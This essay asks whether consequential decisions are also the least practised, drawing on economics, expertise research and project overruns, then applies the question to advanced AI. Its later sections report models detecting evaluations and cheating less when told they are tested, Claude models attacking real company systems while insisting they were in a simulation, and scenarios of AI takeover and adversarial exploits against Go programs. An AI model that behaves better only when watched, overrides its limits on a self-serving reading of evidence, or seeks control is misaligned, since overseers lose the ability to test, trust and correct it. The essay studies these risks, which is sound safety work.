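Plaut, Zhu and Russell chose the last option. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every decision. This is much more demanding than doing well on average, since an agent that runs a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

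The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but it should need to ask less and less often. The first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfect. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and lets the right action in each one be independent of the others. The agent has to guess in the regions it never asked about, and each wrong guess adds a small risk.

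Suppose an AI makes a million decisions spread over 10,000 regions, rarely asks for help, and guesses wrong half the time. Even if each wrong guess has only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe on average, the AI has about a four-in-a-million chance of avoiding one altogether.

Catastrophe is easier to avoid if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The algorithm then follows a strategy learned from the mentor, but asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has asked about before. As the number of decisions grows, the share in which it asks for help approaches zero, and so does its total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

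How quickly this happens depends heavily on the number of features needed to describe a situation. With one feature, the bounds for a million decisions allow about 100,000 requests for help and an added risk of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features, they allow about 720,000 requests and an added risk of 52%. Real situations usually have far more than ten features, so these bounds show that safe learning is possible in principle, but not that it is practical.

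In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose actions permanently change what situations they can reach. The agent's average performance again approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. Declining earns zero, while acting can earn at most one unit or lose any amount. They assume the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less like the familiar ones.

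They prove that an agent can have an infinite expected loss if it always acts at the first opportunity. This can happen if the average unfamiliarity is infinite, even though each situation is only finitely unfamiliar. Suppose the possible loss is 1 unit half the time, 2 units a quarter of the time, 4 units an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds half a unit to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected loss is infinite. The power-law sum diverges at b = 1 for the same reason, since the stakes rise fast enough to offset the falling frequency.

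Liaw and Plaut describe a cautious algorithm that acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones and stops where it has evidence of harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the mix of situations stays the same, though it needs far more experience as the number of features grows. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the algorithm has no safe way to find out whether acting is beneficial, so it has to keep declining to act, even if acting would have been harmless.

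Declining to decide is useful only when doing nothing is safe. A government that receives an ultimatum does not have that option, because letting the deadline pass is also a decision.

To ask for help when it should, the agent has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, and some situations look more familiar than they are. In the chess variant where pawns can capture backwards, the opening position looks ordinary. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor's performance, so they are of little use if the mentor would choose badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the AI for that purpose. A surgeon supervising an AI has probably seen similar operations before, but when a decision is unprecedented, the mentor may have no relevant experience either.

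## Are the most consequential human decisions also the least practised?

Nobody has measured how steeply stakes rise as decisions get rarer, even for people. But people and institutions have long made important decisions, and their record gives some idea of when high-stakes decisions are also novel.

### From milk to retirement

One argument that the most consequential decisions are also the least practised comes from a dispute in economics. After psychologists showed that people make predictable mistakes in simple experiments, many economists replied that these mistakes would disappear in real life, because people take more care when more money is at stake and improve with practice. Thaler (2016) points out in *Behavioral Economics* that real decisions seldom offer both high stakes and practice, because people usually face important choices less often.

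Most households buy milk about twice a week. If they buy too much it spoils, and if they buy too little someone has to go out again, so they soon learn the right amount. They buy cars much less often, and homes less often still. People choose a career or a spouse two or three times at most, and they save for retirement once.

Thaler calls this ordering the "Binmore continuum", after the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had expected people to make large decisions better than small ones. In a passage from his book *Misbehaving* quoted by the finance writer Ben Carlson, Thaler replies that Binmore had it backward. If people need practice to choose well, they should choose worse as the stakes rise.

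Suppose a household buys milk twice a week and wastes $3 whenever it buys the wrong amount. It will rarely make this mistake, because it has had so much practice, but even if it got every purchase wrong for 50 years, it would lose about $15,600. If it accepted an interest rate of 6.5% instead of 6% on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, it would lose about $35,000 through a single decision.

Extra care may make up for some of the missing practice, and Thaler agrees that people think harder about buying a car than about ordering lunch. But care does not prevent every mistake. In some experiments, people choose between a bet that almost certainly wins a small prize and a riskier bet with a larger prize. Many prefer the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. When the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran the experiment with real money, participants paid more attention,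 but this inconsistency became more common. The prizes in such experiments are tiny compared with the price of a house, so this is only weak evidence about the largest decisions.

There is better evidence that practice helps. Thaler, in *How economics remembered Humans*, describes a study of New York cab drivers, many of whom stopped work once they had earned a certain amount, so they worked shorter hours on busy days, when they earned more per hour. They could have earned about 5% more by working the same hours every day, and about 10% more by working longer on busy days and shorter on quiet ones. Most of the experienced drivers did work longer on busy days. Some of this difference may be due to less sensible drivers leaving the trade, but drivers can practise this choice every shift. People deciding how much to save for retirement can't practise in the same way, because they usually retire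 only once.

High-stakes decisions also tend to depend on small probabilities, which people often ignore. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked how likely the outcomes were. The experimenters gave another group exact probabilities, but fewer than 20% of that group mentioned probability when explaining their thinking. In insurance experiments, many people would pay nothing for cover, apparently because they treated a small chance of loss as zero.

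These studies suggest that the prospect of a large loss is not enough to make people look up the odds. They do not show that people neglect probabilities more when more is at stake, because they do not compare large decisions with small ones. Presenting the odds differently can help. Managers take earthquakes more seriously when told that a factory has a 1 in 4 chance of being hit over 25 years than when told that it has a 1 in 100 chance each year, although the risk is about the same.

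People who have never faced a decision before often copy others. Those who bought flood or earthquake insurance in the 1970s said their most important reason was that someone else had bought it. Many of the people they copied knew little about the risks or the cost of insurance.

### When does practice produce skill?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. They mostly agreed about when to trust intuition, though they had expected not to. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

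Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it. They had learned the early signs by seeing many sick babies, though they could not at first explain what they had noticed. Experienced fire commanders usually considered only one plan, imagined how it would work, and used it if they found no problem. But a commander who has fought hundreds of ordinary fires may never have seen a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the supports has been damaged.

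In that situation, the commander may feel just as confident as usual. Kahneman and Klein point out that people cannot tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how it feels, so experts may not notice when they have gone beyond what they know. Most professionals are skilled in only some parts of their work. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail.

Practice may also fail to help because there are no reliable cues to learn from. American football teams choose new players every year, with a lot of money at stake. Thaler and Cade Massey compared each player chosen with the next one chosen for the same position. The earlier pick started more games only 52% of the time.

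The same may be true of many decisive situations. Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better at long-term forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to predict. So a leader who had fought several wars might still be unable to predict how the next one would end.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Thaler, business students bet on a coin flip followed by a random number from 1 to 20. A winning bet paid $2 on heads and $3 on tails, so they should have put all their bets on tails, but only about half did. After nine more rounds, with winners paid immediately, only one of the other students had learned to bet only on tails, and one who had started out doing so had stopped. The coin came up heads about half the time, which kept encouraging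 people who had bet on heads.

Even when feedback is accurate, people may stop looking before they have seen a rare outcome. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Some people could try out two gambles for free, as often as they liked, before choosing one to play for money. Others chose after reading a description of the same gambles.

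People who learned about a gamble by trying it tended to give rare outcomes too little weight when choosing, while people who read a description of it tended to give them too much. The main reason for the difference was that people tried the gambles too few times to see every outcome. Someone who tries a gamble 20 times has an 82% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. But some difference remained even when people had seen the outcomes in roughly the right proportions.

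People can make the same decision many times without experiencing its worst outcome. For example, if the annual risk of an earthquake is 1 in 100, about 78% of factory managers who never strengthen their buildings would see no earthquake in 25 years.

### High-stakes work that is routine

Thaler's list covers one household's decisions over a lifetime, but societies divide up work so that some people, such as surgeons, airline pilots and air traffic controllers, make grave decisions every day. A controller has to keep airliners apart throughout every shift, and putting two on a collision course could kill hundreds of people.

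Even driving to the shops is high-stakes, because the driver could steer into oncoming traffic. Drivers are fairly safe despite these stakes because they almost never choose the worst option.

Most of the expected loss could come from unfamiliar situations even if their stakes were no higher than those of routine ones. Suppose a controller gives 100,000 routine instructions, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal mistake in each, and handles ten unfamiliar emergencies, with a 1 in 100 chance of an equally bad mistake in each. On average, the controller would make 0.01 fatal mistakes in routine work and 0.1 in the emergencies. But if the chance of a fatal mistake in each routine instruction were 1 in 100,000, the controller would make an average of one in routine work, ten times as many as in the emergencies.

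Experienced people can still make routine errors often. In a review discussed by Kahneman and Klein, James Shanteau found expertise among test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians fell into both groups because they did some of their tasks well and others badly.

An early 20th-century physician often suspected that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they did develop it, because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Practice made this worse, since every patient he infected seemed to confirm his skill.

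Some disasters that look unprecedented have familiar causes. Kunreuther and colleagues describe the attacks of September 11, 2001 as unique, but say the errors that led to them were not. Terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and destroyed two American embassies in Africa, and there was information that known terrorists were training as pilots. People had failed to protect themselves against an unlikely but terrible loss, as they often do with floods. Still, the relevant warnings are easier to pick out after a disaster than beforehand, when they are mixed in with many others.

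The space shuttle *Challenger* had a similar problem. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, so launching one was no longer new. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had greatly underestimated the risk of an explosion.

### How unusual are one-off projects?

People sometimes think a decision is unprecedented because they have not looked for precedents. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their projects were on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of the 59 projects that scored 7 or more, they searched a database of 6,219 others and found that someone in the same organisation or industry had done something similar.

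One manager gave a 10 to installing standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic. His company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places, but never in that country.

Each extra point on the scale went with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger, so projects scoring 10 went over budget by about 45 percentage points more than projects scoring 1. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that managers who think their project is unique do not learn from others. Complexity, political sensitivity and changing requirements did not explain the overruns on their own. But the study did not assign beliefs to managers at random, and some managers may have called a project unique because it was going badly.

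Even a new kind of decision may have useful precedents if you describe it more broadly. In 2004, a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg how much it might cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg had no data and thought he could not help. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, because dismantling reactors would probably be riskier. The government could start collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis and raise the amount as it learned more.

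This is a version of reference class forecasting. You find a group of similar projects, see how widely their results varied, and work out where yours is likely to fall, without trying to predict the particular events that will affect it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this as moving your best guess towards the group's average and widening your range of uncertainty to match the group's.

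The Olympic Games are a good test, because each one is new to its organisers, but there have been many before. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg compare their costs with those of other projects, after removing inflation:

| Type of project | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% |
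| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% |
| Road | 2,250 | 16% | 42% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% |

Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute the Olympic overruns partly to inexperience, which they call "Eternal Beginner Syndrome". The Games keep moving, so each host has to learn the job again. But hosts also cannot easily withdraw or postpone the opening, they have to cover any overrun, and bidders have reasons to make their plans look cheap. A programme to pass knowledge between hosts began with Sydney 2000, but it has not solved the problem. Overruns fell until 2008 and then rose again.

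Losses can be concentrated in a minority of cases even in a common type of project. The IT projects went over budget by 73% on average, but 59% of them finished on or under budget, so the other 41% must have gone over by at least 178% on average. A manager could oversee several successful projects without learning how badly one can go wrong.

An Olympic host can still use the record of past Games to set a realistic budget. Half of them went over budget by more than 118%, so a host that wanted an even chance of staying within its budget would have to add 118% to the original estimate. For an 80% chance, it would have to add 273%. Hosts usually add only 10% to 15%.

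The record is less useful for predicting the worst case. In earlier work, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that Olympic overruns fit a power law with an infinite average, so occasional extreme cases keep changing the average of past Games, however many you include. You can still estimate the median, but the next overrun could exceed the largest so far, 720% for Montreal in 1976, which left the city with debt that took 30 years to pay off.

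Precedents for wars and revolutions are harder to use than precedents for building projects. A broad category contains more cases, but they are less like the one at hand, and Tetlock's results suggest that knowing a lot about past cases may not help much. The projects in the uniqueness study were ordinary corporate work, so finding precedents for all 59 does not show that governments can find equally good ones for their most serious decisions.

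### Why might high stakes and novelty go together?

People tend to fix dangers that recur. Suppose a factory has 90 injuries a year from an unguarded saw and ten from assorted freak accidents. If a guard cuts the saw injuries to five, freak accidents will cause two-thirds of the injuries instead of a tenth, although they are no more common or severe than before.

This can explain why much of the remaining harm in aviation or industry might come from unusual situations, but it does not mean that those situations had higher stakes to begin with. One serious accident can be enough to prompt changes, as when the US Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress after the warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

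But someone has to notice the harm and have a reason to prevent it. Thaler describes gym members who paid $70 a month and went about four times, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. They could repeat this mistake every month, because the gym made money from it and a rival had little to gain by pointing it out.

Irreversible choices can also be new because making one may use up your only chance to make it. If you retire with too little money, you cannot go back to the age of 25 and start saving. This applies only when the permanent loss falls on the person or institution making the choice. A surgeon may get better at removing gallbladders over hundreds of operations, even though each removal is permanent for the patient.

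A choice that is new to you may be familiar to others. Millions of people have already retired, and first-time home buyers can get help from people who arrange mortgages every day. But an experienced adviser may not act in your interest. Thaler notes that some lenders made a lot of money from unwise mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

A government deciding whether to start a war it might not survive has fewer comparable cases to learn from, and may not use them well. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a study of the Japanese navy's chief of staff in 1941, which found that his discussions with officials became more rhetorical and did less to connect different considerations as the decision to attack the United States approached.

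Finally, an unusual event can have high stakes because it upsets many plans at once. Before 2008, many American homeowners had mortgages with low initial interest rates. When the rates rose, some could keep paying only by refinancing, which depended on house prices continuing to rise. When a single homeowner loses a job, the bank has usually dealt with the problem before. But when house prices fell across the country, households, banks and governments all had to make large decisions at the same time, in conditions that few of them had planned for.

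This mechanism explains losses that spread through an economy or a society because people relied on the same assumption. Pandemics can cause such losses, as when the one that postponed the Tokyo Olympics also closed schools, borders and offices around the world. Most unusual events do not, and a snowfall in May may matter only to fruit growers. The mechanism also does not explain why a patient's choice of cancer treatment is both grave and unfamiliar, since that would be true even if everyone else's plans were going well.

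## Would an advanced AI's decisive choices be new to it?

A decision that is new to a person may not be new to an AI. Most people retire only once, but an AI could advise millions of people about their pensions, and its developer could have it practice in simulations first. Training could in this way cover many of the rare situations that would otherwise be new to it.

Some decisive situations are much harder to rehearse. A developer cannot test an AI by giving it a real chance to take control of the world, because an AI that failed the test would have control. The developer could simulate such a chance, but the AI might realise that nothing was at stake. So an AI could face its most important choice without ever having made one like it.

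### First critical tries

People who worry about this often say that humanity has to get AI right on the "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that almost anything can count as a critical try. Drinking from a bottle of water counts, because if the water contained a deadly poison, you would not get to learn from the mistake. But the water is very unlikely to be poisoned, so this is no reason to worry.

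Carlsmith therefore ties the phrase to a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if its attempt to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe from a takeover even if the AI has bad motives, because the attempt would fail. Afterwards, they are safe only if the AI chooses not to try. The first time an AI has this advantage is the first critical try, and people may not know it is happening. More critical tries may follow, since developers could go on to build an even more powerful AI.

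In a later essay, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they then have to rely on it to behave well where misbehaviour would be catastrophic.

Suppose an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent tests. If it failed one test in 1,000 on average, it would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so the developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. But this estimate applies only to situations drawn from the same mix as the tests, and that mix doesn't include a real chance to take over the world.

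Safe tests also become scarcer as AI becomes more capable. A long conversation with a tester is harmless if the AI is bad at manipulating people, but could be dangerous if the AI is extremely good at it. Other tests are safe but impractical, such as tasks that take many months to complete.

Carlsmith is concerned with an AI's motives, which could be coherent and still terrible. But inconsistencies can survive for the same reason that bad motives can. For example, an AI might rather obey its developer than cure a disease, rather cure the disease than obey the law, and rather obey the law than its developer. If it has never had enough power for these aims to conflict, its circular preferences have never caused a loss, and nobody has had a reason to correct them. The AI would be coherent in a decisive situation only if consistency learned elsewhere carried over.

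One reply is that people can learn enough from similar situations with lower stakes. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded on the first attempt because engineers had learned from less dangerous work. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown almost the whole mission, turning back about 15 kilometres above the Moon's surface. Carlsmith also says he can be confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. And an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

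Whether this reply works depends on how broadly an AI's learning carries over. Taking over a country would be new to an AI, but it is a case of taking something without permission, which developers can test on a small scale. They can leave a forbidden file within an AI's reach thousands of times and see whether the AI opens it. If the AI treats opening the file and taking over a country as the same kind of act, its behavior in the test is good evidence of whether it would attempt a takeover. However, an AI may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it, whereas the Moon's gravity was the same whether or not engineers were testing a spacecraft.

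### Can an AI tell a test from real use?

AI models are already quite good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models judged 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

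These models were asked directly, but others raise the subject unprompted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

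Considering the possibility of a test is different from detecting one. If a model also had this suspicion in 96% of its real work, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work. But an earlier model's suspicions were strong evidence of a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of tests for scheming and in only 0.018% of real conversations.

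It is less clear how much these suspicions affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings compared. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what you would expect if they were trying to look safe in tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

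Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This tentative result came from a couple of days' work on a single task.

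Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside its models, using tools that read their internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these tools linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

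A test can still be useful if the AI sometimes fails to recognise it. Suppose an AI would seize control if it believed it had a real opportunity, and it mistakes one in ten simulated opportunities for real ones. Twenty independent tests would have an 88% chance of exposing it, but only a 2% chance if it mistakes one in 1,000. An AI that was unsure might also pass up a real opportunity in case it was a test.

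Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each type of traditional test.

However, a developer can replay only past conversations. OpenAI says the method is representative of risks above a certain prevalence in current use. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million conversations, a random sample of 224,000 has about an 80% chance of missing it. There are also no past conversations with an AI that could have taken over the world. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from one written for Anthropic's staff, predicts that models will eventually recognise even tests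 built from real use, because past data differ systematically from future data.

### When real stakes look like a test

An AI can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the real internet.

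The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

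Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic the most. It kept saying that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Mythos 5's goal also seemed to affect how it interpreted the evidence. When other copies of the model saw only individual results from the incident, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Part of this difference could be reasonable, since the original copy had been given a reason to expect a simulation. But Anthropic concluded that the model was interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

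AISI found a related inconsistency in the same model after a separate incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This behaviour is incoherent if the model ranks avoiding such harm above completing the exercise. If it cares more about the exercise, its choices may be consistent, but its priorities are bad.

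Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Each feature may have been familiar by itself, but the combination was new to the testers.

It was also extremely rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. A random sample of a million transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of the seven.

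These situations were not decisive. The models kept to their assigned tasks, did not try to hide their actions, and caused limited harm, so Anthropic could study what had gone wrong and add similar exercises to its tests. In one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever a model took such an action, it had concluded that something about the situation was fake. This time it was right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

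### How many tries will developers get?

Developers may be able to learn from limited failures, which is a good reason to doubt that everything depends on one try. The first general-purpose AIs were far too weak to take over the world, and developers have since seen many such systems fail. If AI keeps improving in fairly small steps, each generation will provide evidence about the next. The first AI with a decisive strategic advantage would then follow many earlier attempts, and earlier AIs could have helped to make it safe.

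Some evidence suggests that this kind of learning works. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use.

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations, which helps show when gradual deployment is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about an AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the AI.

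Suppose an AI handles 10,000 refund requests a day, and a new kind of fraud makes it wrongly approve 1% of them at $50 each. If the developer takes a week to notice and retrain it, the mistake costs $35,000. New frauds may keep appearing, but the company can survive them and keep correcting the AI. By contrast, an AI that controls a dam's floodgates could flood a town on its first day, before the developer has a chance to correct it.

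A guarantee that average regret will approach zero is good enough for the refund system, but not for the dam. The speed of correction matters as well as the size of the mistake. If the developer needed ten years to notice the fraud, the refund system could lose about $18 million.

Gradual deployment can give an AI experience with many of the rare situations that would otherwise be new to it, but only those that first arise while mistakes are tolerable. It may also give misleading evidence about whether an AI would attempt a takeover. An AI that is too weak to succeed has little reason to try, so a trustworthy AI and one waiting for a better opportunity could behave the same way. Their behavior might differ only once they are powerful enough to have a real chance of succeeding.

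Even so, Carlsmith notes that if an AI behaves well in its first dangerous situation, this is meaningful evidence that the developer's methods work. The AI may also be able to help make its successors safe.

### Must there be a decisive choice?

People might be able to prevent an AI from ever having a decisive strategic advantage. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how many AIs would have to seek power and whether they would have to work together:

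| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for humans to lose control | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs try to take over together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because preventing them from coordinating is not enough |
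| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to notice and respond |

Only a unilateral advantage makes everything depend on one AI's choice. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible and worthwhile to prevent any AI from having one, for example by spreading power widely and improving defences. But if the only way to stop a powerful hacking AI is to use other powerful AIs for cybersecurity, all of them together might be able to take over.

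AIs that never communicate could still seek power at the same time, because a war or natural disaster might make it easier for all of them to succeed. One unusual event could force many decisions at once, in conditions few had prepared for, as happened when American house prices fell. So even if no single AI has a decisive choice, the choices that matter most could be unfamiliar to the AIs making them.

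Power could also shift through ordinary decisions, without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. To save money, a company might replace its accountants and a tax office might replace its clerks. As institutions came to depend less on people's work and cooperation, they would have less reason to serve people's interests.

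If this is how humans lose control, the stakes will be spread over millions of routine choices that AIs have had plenty of practice making, so incoherence in rare situations will matter much less. Developers might still fail to correct the problem, because each decision looks sensible and the harm comes from their combined effect. A company that dismissed its last accountants ten years ago may also find it hard to go back to having people do the work.

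### What if an opponent chooses the situation?

An opponent can increase an AI's expected loss by making a rare kind of situation common. Suppose an AI that negotiates contracts makes terrible decisions about a kind of contract that normally comes up once in 100,000 contracts. It will lose little in ordinary business, but someone who knows about the weakness can offer it that kind of contract every time.

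Researchers demonstrated this between 2022 and 2024 with programs that play Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs, including KataGo, were already far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. Although this opponent lost to amateurs, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

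The opponent's main method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't recognize the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Such rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo probably learned little about them when it trained by playing against itself.

This was partly a failure of coherence. A program that judges a position safely won should not judge it lost a few moves later if those moves were foreseeable. One of KataGo's stored judgements conflicted with others that should have followed from it. Nobody could have seen this from the program's overwhelming record against ordinary opponents.

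Extra search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games. It lost more than 97% when it examined about 4,000 simulated lines of play per move, and 72% when it examined 10 million. People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

Later defences stopped some of the known attacks but didn't fix the general fault, so new attacks still worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Freshly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against these defences, respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

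Such weaknesses might be much harder for an opponent to discover in a real crisis. The attackers in these experiments could practise against KataGo as often as they liked and use its neural network to predict its moves. A government facing a rival's military AI could not normally do this, and it might not get a second chance if its first attempt failed. But if it had stolen a copy of the AI, or the AI was based on a model that anyone could download, it could rehearse in private. Without a copy, it could practise on a similar AI, though this may be much less effective. The attacker trained on KataGo won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and about 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

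## Does consistency learned on familiar cases hold on new and harder ones?

There are two opposing predictions about how consistent an AI will be in situations its training did not cover. One is that a learner with limited capacity will spend most of it on common cases and choose less consistently in rare ones. The other is that training on a wide enough range of situations will teach the AI a general way of choosing that also works in new ones.

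The first prediction follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a student has 100 hours to prepare for a test. One kind of question makes up 95% of the test and another makes up 5%, and the student's error rate on each kind is inversely proportional to the hours spent on it. To get the best mark, the student should spend about 81 hours on the common kind and 19 on the rare kind, and will then get rare questions wrong about 4.4 times as often as common ones. If each rare question were worth 19 times as many marks, the student should divide the time equally. But developers can give a rare situation extra weight in an AI's training only if they have thought of it, and the student would spend no time on a kind of question that never appears on the test.

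The second prediction starts from the same limit on capacity. Learning one method that works for a thousand kinds of situation may take less capacity than learning a separate answer for each. An AI that learned such a method might explicitly maximise expected utility, and keep doing so in a situation unlike any it was trained on.

However, nobody could be sure what the AI would be maximising there. Many utility functions would lead to the same choices in training and different ones elsewhere. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy, and people now satisfy it with drinks that contain none. So even if the second prediction is right, the AI may consistently pursue something its developers never intended.

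### Do learners do worse on rare versions of a task?

People seem to adapt their judgement to the problems they meet most. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Ishita Dasgupta, Samuel Gershman and colleagues gave two groups of people problems that required combining a base rate with new evidence. The base rate was usually more informative in one group's problems, and the evidence was in the other's. When both groups then faced the same problems, each relied more on the source that had been more informative earlier. The researchers propose that people learn a quick approximation, which is accurate for common problems and less accurate for others, instead of working out each answer from scratch.

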